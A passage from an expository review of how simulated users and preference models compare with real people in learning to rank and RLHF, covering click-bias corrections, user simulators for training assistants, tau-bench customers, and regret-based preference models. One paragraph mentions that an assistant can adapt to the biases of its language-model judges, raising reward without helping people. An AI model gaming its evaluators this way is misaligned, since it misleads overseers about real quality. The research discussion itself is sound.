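Real users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. Hager and colleagues doubt that this alone explains the result, because position-based corrections still helped in simulations with more complicated users. Baidu's ranker was also already strong, and in simulations by Niu and colleagues, a strong ranker was enough to cancel the benefit of the corrections. Finally, the experts graded many results that were far less relevant than the ones users saw.

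Experts and searchers may also value different things. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) notes that clicks reflect a page's authority, quality and attractiveness as well as its relevance to the query. If so, expert grades are not the users' true reward, and the Baidu scores can't show how much a wrong click model worsens the learned ranking for users. The live test on scientific articles avoided this problem by using users' own clicks to choose the winner.

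Recent work adds factors that the standard click models leave out. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) accounts for features such as a result's height on the page and whether it is a video or an advertisement. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that existing methods assume an average user and lose their guarantee when users behave differently.

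Suppose half of all users always look at the fourth result and the other half never do. The result appeals to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so 40% of searches lead to a click on it. Dividing that 40% by the correct average propensity of 50% gives an estimated appeal of 80%, although the true average is 50%.

*RewardRank* (2025) trains a model to predict the value of a whole ranking instead of using an explicit click model. The learned model can also be wrong, so the method adds a penalty for relying too heavily on noisy feedback.

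## Simulated users compared with people

Most of the tests described so far involved no real users. Hong and colleagues came closer to real users by using a program that imitated ten Lunar Lander players, and Li and colleagues did so by using a vision-language model whose errors nobody had designed. A learner that copes with a wide range of simulated users can still fail with people if people do something that none of the simulated users does.

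### Assistants trained on different simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small language model to be better assistants, varying only the simulated user used in training.

These simulated users differ in much more than choice noise. They write whole messages, so they can differ in what they ask for, how much they reveal and how they react to a poor reply. The assistant's reward comes from two other language models, which score each finished conversation using a description of what the user wanted, and is not inferred from the user's choices. The simulated user determines which conversations the assistant learns from.

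Suh and colleagues built four simulated users from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **Basic role-play:** A prompt tells the model to act as a person with a certain goal.
- **Role-play with real openings:** The first message comes from a real user, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** The prompt describes a manner, such as impatience.
- **Fine-tuned:** The model has learned to predict real users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models.

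In the main test, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They talked to two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns, picked the better reply each turn and continued from that reply. The assistants were the original model, a copy trained with basic role-play and a copy trained with the fine-tuned user.

The table also gives results from WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real WildChat users. Three more language models checked the replies against a list of requirements. A result of 50% would mean an even match.

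| Comparison | Wins with people (95% interval) | Wins on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained over original | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned-user-trained over original | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned-user-trained over role-play-trained | 57.3% (53.4 to 61.1) | 63.9% |

Training the assistant with basic role-played users raised its reward but made no detectable difference to people. Training it with a fine-tuned simulated user led to a modest but clear improvement. Participants often described that assistant as more personal and aware of the context, though some found it long-winded when they wanted something short.

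WildBench ranks the assistants in the same order but shows larger gains. Its tasks are different, and it may favour the fine-tuned user because both draw on WildChat.

Assistants trained with the more realistic role-play users did better on WildBench than those trained with the basic one. They beat the original 59.9% of the time when trained with real openings and 61.3% when trained with personas. Using a larger and newer model for the role-play brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model playing a user writes more fluently but not more like a real user. A larger fine-tuned user, however, raised the win rate over the original from 68.4% to 75.0%.

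In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with basic role-play. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding, where tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends less on how the assistant deals with the user.

### Other simulators as a substitute for people

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulated user, including a second fine-tuned simulated user based on later conversations. The table shows the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Some users are harder to satisfy than others, so rewards can be compared only within a column.

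| Assistant trained with | Tested: basic role-play | Tested: real openings | Tested: personas | Tested: fine-tuned | Tested: second fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Real openings | 87.6 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Personas | 87.6 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

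When tested with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with basic role-play scored 9.6 points lower than the assistant trained for that user. But the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did at least as well with each role-play user as the assistant trained for that role-play user. Schatzmann and colleagues had found something similar with simulated telephone callers. Strategies learned from the better simulations also worked with the crudest one.

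With the fine-tuned user, the gap also grew during a conversation. Rewards fell at later turns, and they fell faster for an assistant trained on role-play with real openings than for the one trained on the fine-tuned user. With role-play users, the gap stayed about the same.

Suh and colleagues infer that testing an assistant on simulated users it has not practised with can be a practical substitute for testing it on people. Their results support this for ranking the trained assistants, since the one trained with the fine-tuned user did best both with unfamiliar simulated users and with people.

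The results are less encouraging for measuring improvement. In tests with the fine-tuned user, basic role-play training raised the reward from 60.9 to 72.9, more than half the gain from training with the fine-tuned user itself, but people saw no improvement. One possible reason is that the same two language models gave the scores in training and in this test. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can adapt to its judges' biases, so they used different judges for WildBench. Changing only the simulated user does not detect this adaptation.

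The result of such a test also depends on which simulated users it includes. The assistant trained with personas was 1.0 to 1.2 points behind the one trained with the fine-tuned user on the three role-play users, but 6.0 points behind on the second fine-tuned user. A test with only role-play users, even several, would have missed most of this difference because they share unrealistic habits.

People tried only three of the five assistants, and only on writing tasks. They did not try the assistants trained with real openings and personas, so it is unknown whether people would rank those assistants as the simulated users did.

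### Customers who are too cooperative

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Normally, a language model plays the customer. In this study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and 31 simulated customers did the same tasks with the same agent.

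The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people, and gave more information at once. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the models tested.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, while simulated customers often changed course politely. These figures are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns.

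The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people as customers and more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8%. A customer who states every relevant detail at the start and never loses patience makes the job easier. People tested only one agent, so the study cannot show whether simulated customers would also rank agents in the wrong order.

Simulated users can also give feedback after a conversation, but their feedback was too positive. On short rating scales, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on how human it seemed, and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

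The benchmark's measure of success, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, also agreed poorly with people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A mismatch test takes the true reward as given, but here the reward the researchers wrote down was often not what users cared about.

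Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulated user resembles people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. More capable models were reliably more realistic only among those from OpenAI.

Fine-tuned simulated users did no better. UserLM-8B, one of the four that Zhou and colleagues tested, scored only 62.0 and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues had followed its recipe for their own fine-tuned user. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with human users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to realistic behaviour.

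The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Suh and colleagues asked whether practising with a simulated user improves an assistant, and Zhou and colleagues asked whether the simulated user behaves like a person. The settings also differ. WildChat contains real requests for help with writing and similar tasks, so it is good preparation for simulating someone who wants a blog post, but not for simulating someone who has to follow a script about a flight booking. A simulated user that is useful for one purpose may therefore be a poor substitute for people for another.

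Finding a simulated user's faults is also easier than making it more realistic. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found. Some of the simulated customer's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions.

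### When a script and a person disagree

Scripted teachers in robotics are much simpler than these simulated customers, but their answers can also differ from people's. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained the same learners on answers from both. The scripted teacher answered without error according to the benchmark's own reward function. The human teachers were the researchers themselves, who watched pairs of three-second clips.

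The table compares three learners. The standard one gives each moment of a clip its own reward and adds these rewards up. The second also uses earlier moments when it scores a moment. The third, Preference Transformer, does this too but can give some moments more weight than others. Scores are averages over four datasets for each type of task, with eight runs per dataset, and higher scores are better.

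| Task | Teacher | Standard | With history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

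On the hopping and walking tasks, the learners ranked differently with scripted and human teachers. With the scripted teacher, Preference Transformer did about as well as the standard learner and worse than the learner with history. With human teachers, it did much better than both. However, nearly all of the change comes from the hopping robot, whose results varied widely between runs, so the reversal is less certain than the averages suggest.

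Human answers differed from the scripted ones by more than added noise. On one of the maze datasets, Preference Transformer scored 42 with human teachers and 23 with scripted ones.

The script and the humans often preferred different clips because they had different reward functions. In one maze example, the script chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, although the robot had flipped over, and the human chose the other clip. The human teachers had instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen over, but the script's reward had no penalty for this. Changing the script's error rate therefore could not have made it answer like a person.

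Kim and colleagues conclude that scripted teachers can give misleading results. Their human teachers were experts who knew the tasks well, so the experiment does not show how ordinary users would differ from scripted teachers.

### What people look for in a clip

A person may also share the learner's reward function but use it differently when comparing clips. The usual user model compares the summed reward of the clips, while the alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. This shortfall is also called regret, but here it applies to a clip instead of to learned behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

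regret of a clip = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given position. The regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per move and starts five moves from its destination, so V(start) = −5. In one clip, the van makes two moves towards the destination. It scores −2 and ends with V = −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip, it makes two moves away from the destination. It also scores −2 but ends with V = −7, so its regret is 4. The usual model predicts that people are indifferent between the clips, because both score −2. A Boltzmann user with β = 1 who compares regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

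The researchers tested both models on 50 people in a game of this kind, where a van earns money for reaching its destination and pays for each move. Participants were taught what everything in the game was worth, so the researchers knew the reward function they were supposed to use. Researchers usually don't know this when they test on people, but teaching it gave participants a goal that wasn't their own. The participants gave 1,812 usable comparisons.

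The regret model predicted people's answers better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. At these losses, the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer the person gave, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Neither model predicted individual answers well, although part of the loss is unavoidable because people could also answer that two clips were equally good.

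With about 18 to 90 comparisons, a learner that assumed the regret model also reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the other learner. With several hundred, both always reached it, though the regret learner usually did slightly better.

The summed-reward learner can learn the wrong behavior if it only compares clips of equal length. If the reward for every move rises by 2, the totals of both clips rise by the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But in a game where the reward for each move is -1, this change would make it 1, and the best plan would then be to keep driving forever. To avoid this problem, the researchers added comparisons with clips that ended early. Without them, the summed-reward learner did worse than a van that moved at random.

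The difference between the two models matters mainly for tasks with several steps. It largely disappears when people compare single replies from a chatbot, as they usually do in language-model training.

### What people expect of the agent

The regret model assumes that people judge an action by what a perfect agent could do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge it by what they expect this particular agent to do next. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while someone with the same values who expects it to swerve will prefer the inland road. A learner that assumes both people expect perfect driving could wrongly infer that the second person prefers longer routes.

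To see whether such expectations influence real preferences, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

Each group had 46 people once those who failed attention checks were removed and the groups were balanced. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious answers roughly two times in three. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

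The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so its results may not apply to their less certain choices. The crash video could also have affected answers by making people think more about safety in general, rather than through their beliefs about the car. Participants' written comments suggest that beliefs did change, since those who had seen the crash described the car as less capable.

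Dandekar and colleagues also asked which expectations lead to the best results. In a simplified setting with error-free answers, they proved that if a person misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained agent loses at most

δ/(1 − γ)

in total reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can cost up to 10 points.

They then simulated an agent that had to reach a goal near cliffs and moved at random some fraction of the time. A simulated user compared the agent's routes while assuming a certain rate of random moves. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.4 points with a user who knew this and −8.5 with one who thought it never moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, it scored 7.9 points with a user who knew this and 3.5 with one who expected random moves half the time.

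When 10% of the agent's moves were random, it did better with a user who expected no random moves (3.1 points) than with one who knew the true rate (1.5). At 30%, knowing the true rate gave only a slight advantage. Telling people about an agent's limitations, as Dandekar and colleagues suggest, is therefore likely to help when the limitations are severe but may not help otherwise.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

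In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues change how people answer so that the learner's existing model becomes more accurate, whereas the usual response to these findings is to build a better user model. They used the same delivery game and again taught people its reward function. They then influenced some participants towards comparing summed reward and others towards comparing regret, while a control group only said which path they preferred.

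They tried three methods:

- **Displaying the numbers:** The screen shows each clip's summed reward or regret. This requires knowing the true reward, so it serves only as a proof of concept.
- **Training:** People learn to calculate one of the two quantities, then practise using it with feedback.
- **Changing the question:** Instead of being asked which path they prefer, people are asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

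The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended model ranks higher. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second for the influenced group.

| Method | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training in one game, answering in another | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
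| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the numbers and training people each had a clear effect. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only towards summed reward. As in the earlier study, people's answers in every control group already fitted regret better than summed reward, so there was less room for improvement.

Training people to choose by regret did not carry over to a new game. These participants reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on summed reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in two games was too tiring. In another test, where some moves had random results, changing the question did not significantly affect how often people's answers matched the intended model.

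These groups are very small. The statistical tests also treat each person's answers, about 50 of them, as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Many participants were excluded from the analysis. In the experiment that changed the question, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of 60 people for poor understanding or inattention.

The learned rewards usually improved along with the fit. In one clear exception, people trained to compare summed reward did so, but a learner that assumed summed reward did worse with their answers than with the control group's. The data contained too few clips that ended early, so the learner again had trouble working out the right reward for each move. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results a lot. Making people match the learner's model does not help if the model cannot recover the reward from the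 questions asked.

A more basic objection is that such training may change what people express as well as how they express it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change only how people's underlying reward function leads to answers, not the function itself. They could separate the two in their experiments because they had assigned the reward function themselves. With a real user's own values, nobody could check whether the training had changed them.

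In a survey after the training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for summed reward, so people trained on summed reward were often giving answers they did not fully agree with.

Those answers can still be useful if the learner interprets them correctly. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car scraping the wall as it escapes. Someone who has learned to compare summed reward will choose the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet. A learner that assumes summed reward won't infer from this choice that the person likes crashes, but it will need other clips to learn how bad crashes are.

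Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately collect people's comparisons of both outcomes and decisions. Comparing outcomes can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparing decisions can show that buying the ticket was a mistake.
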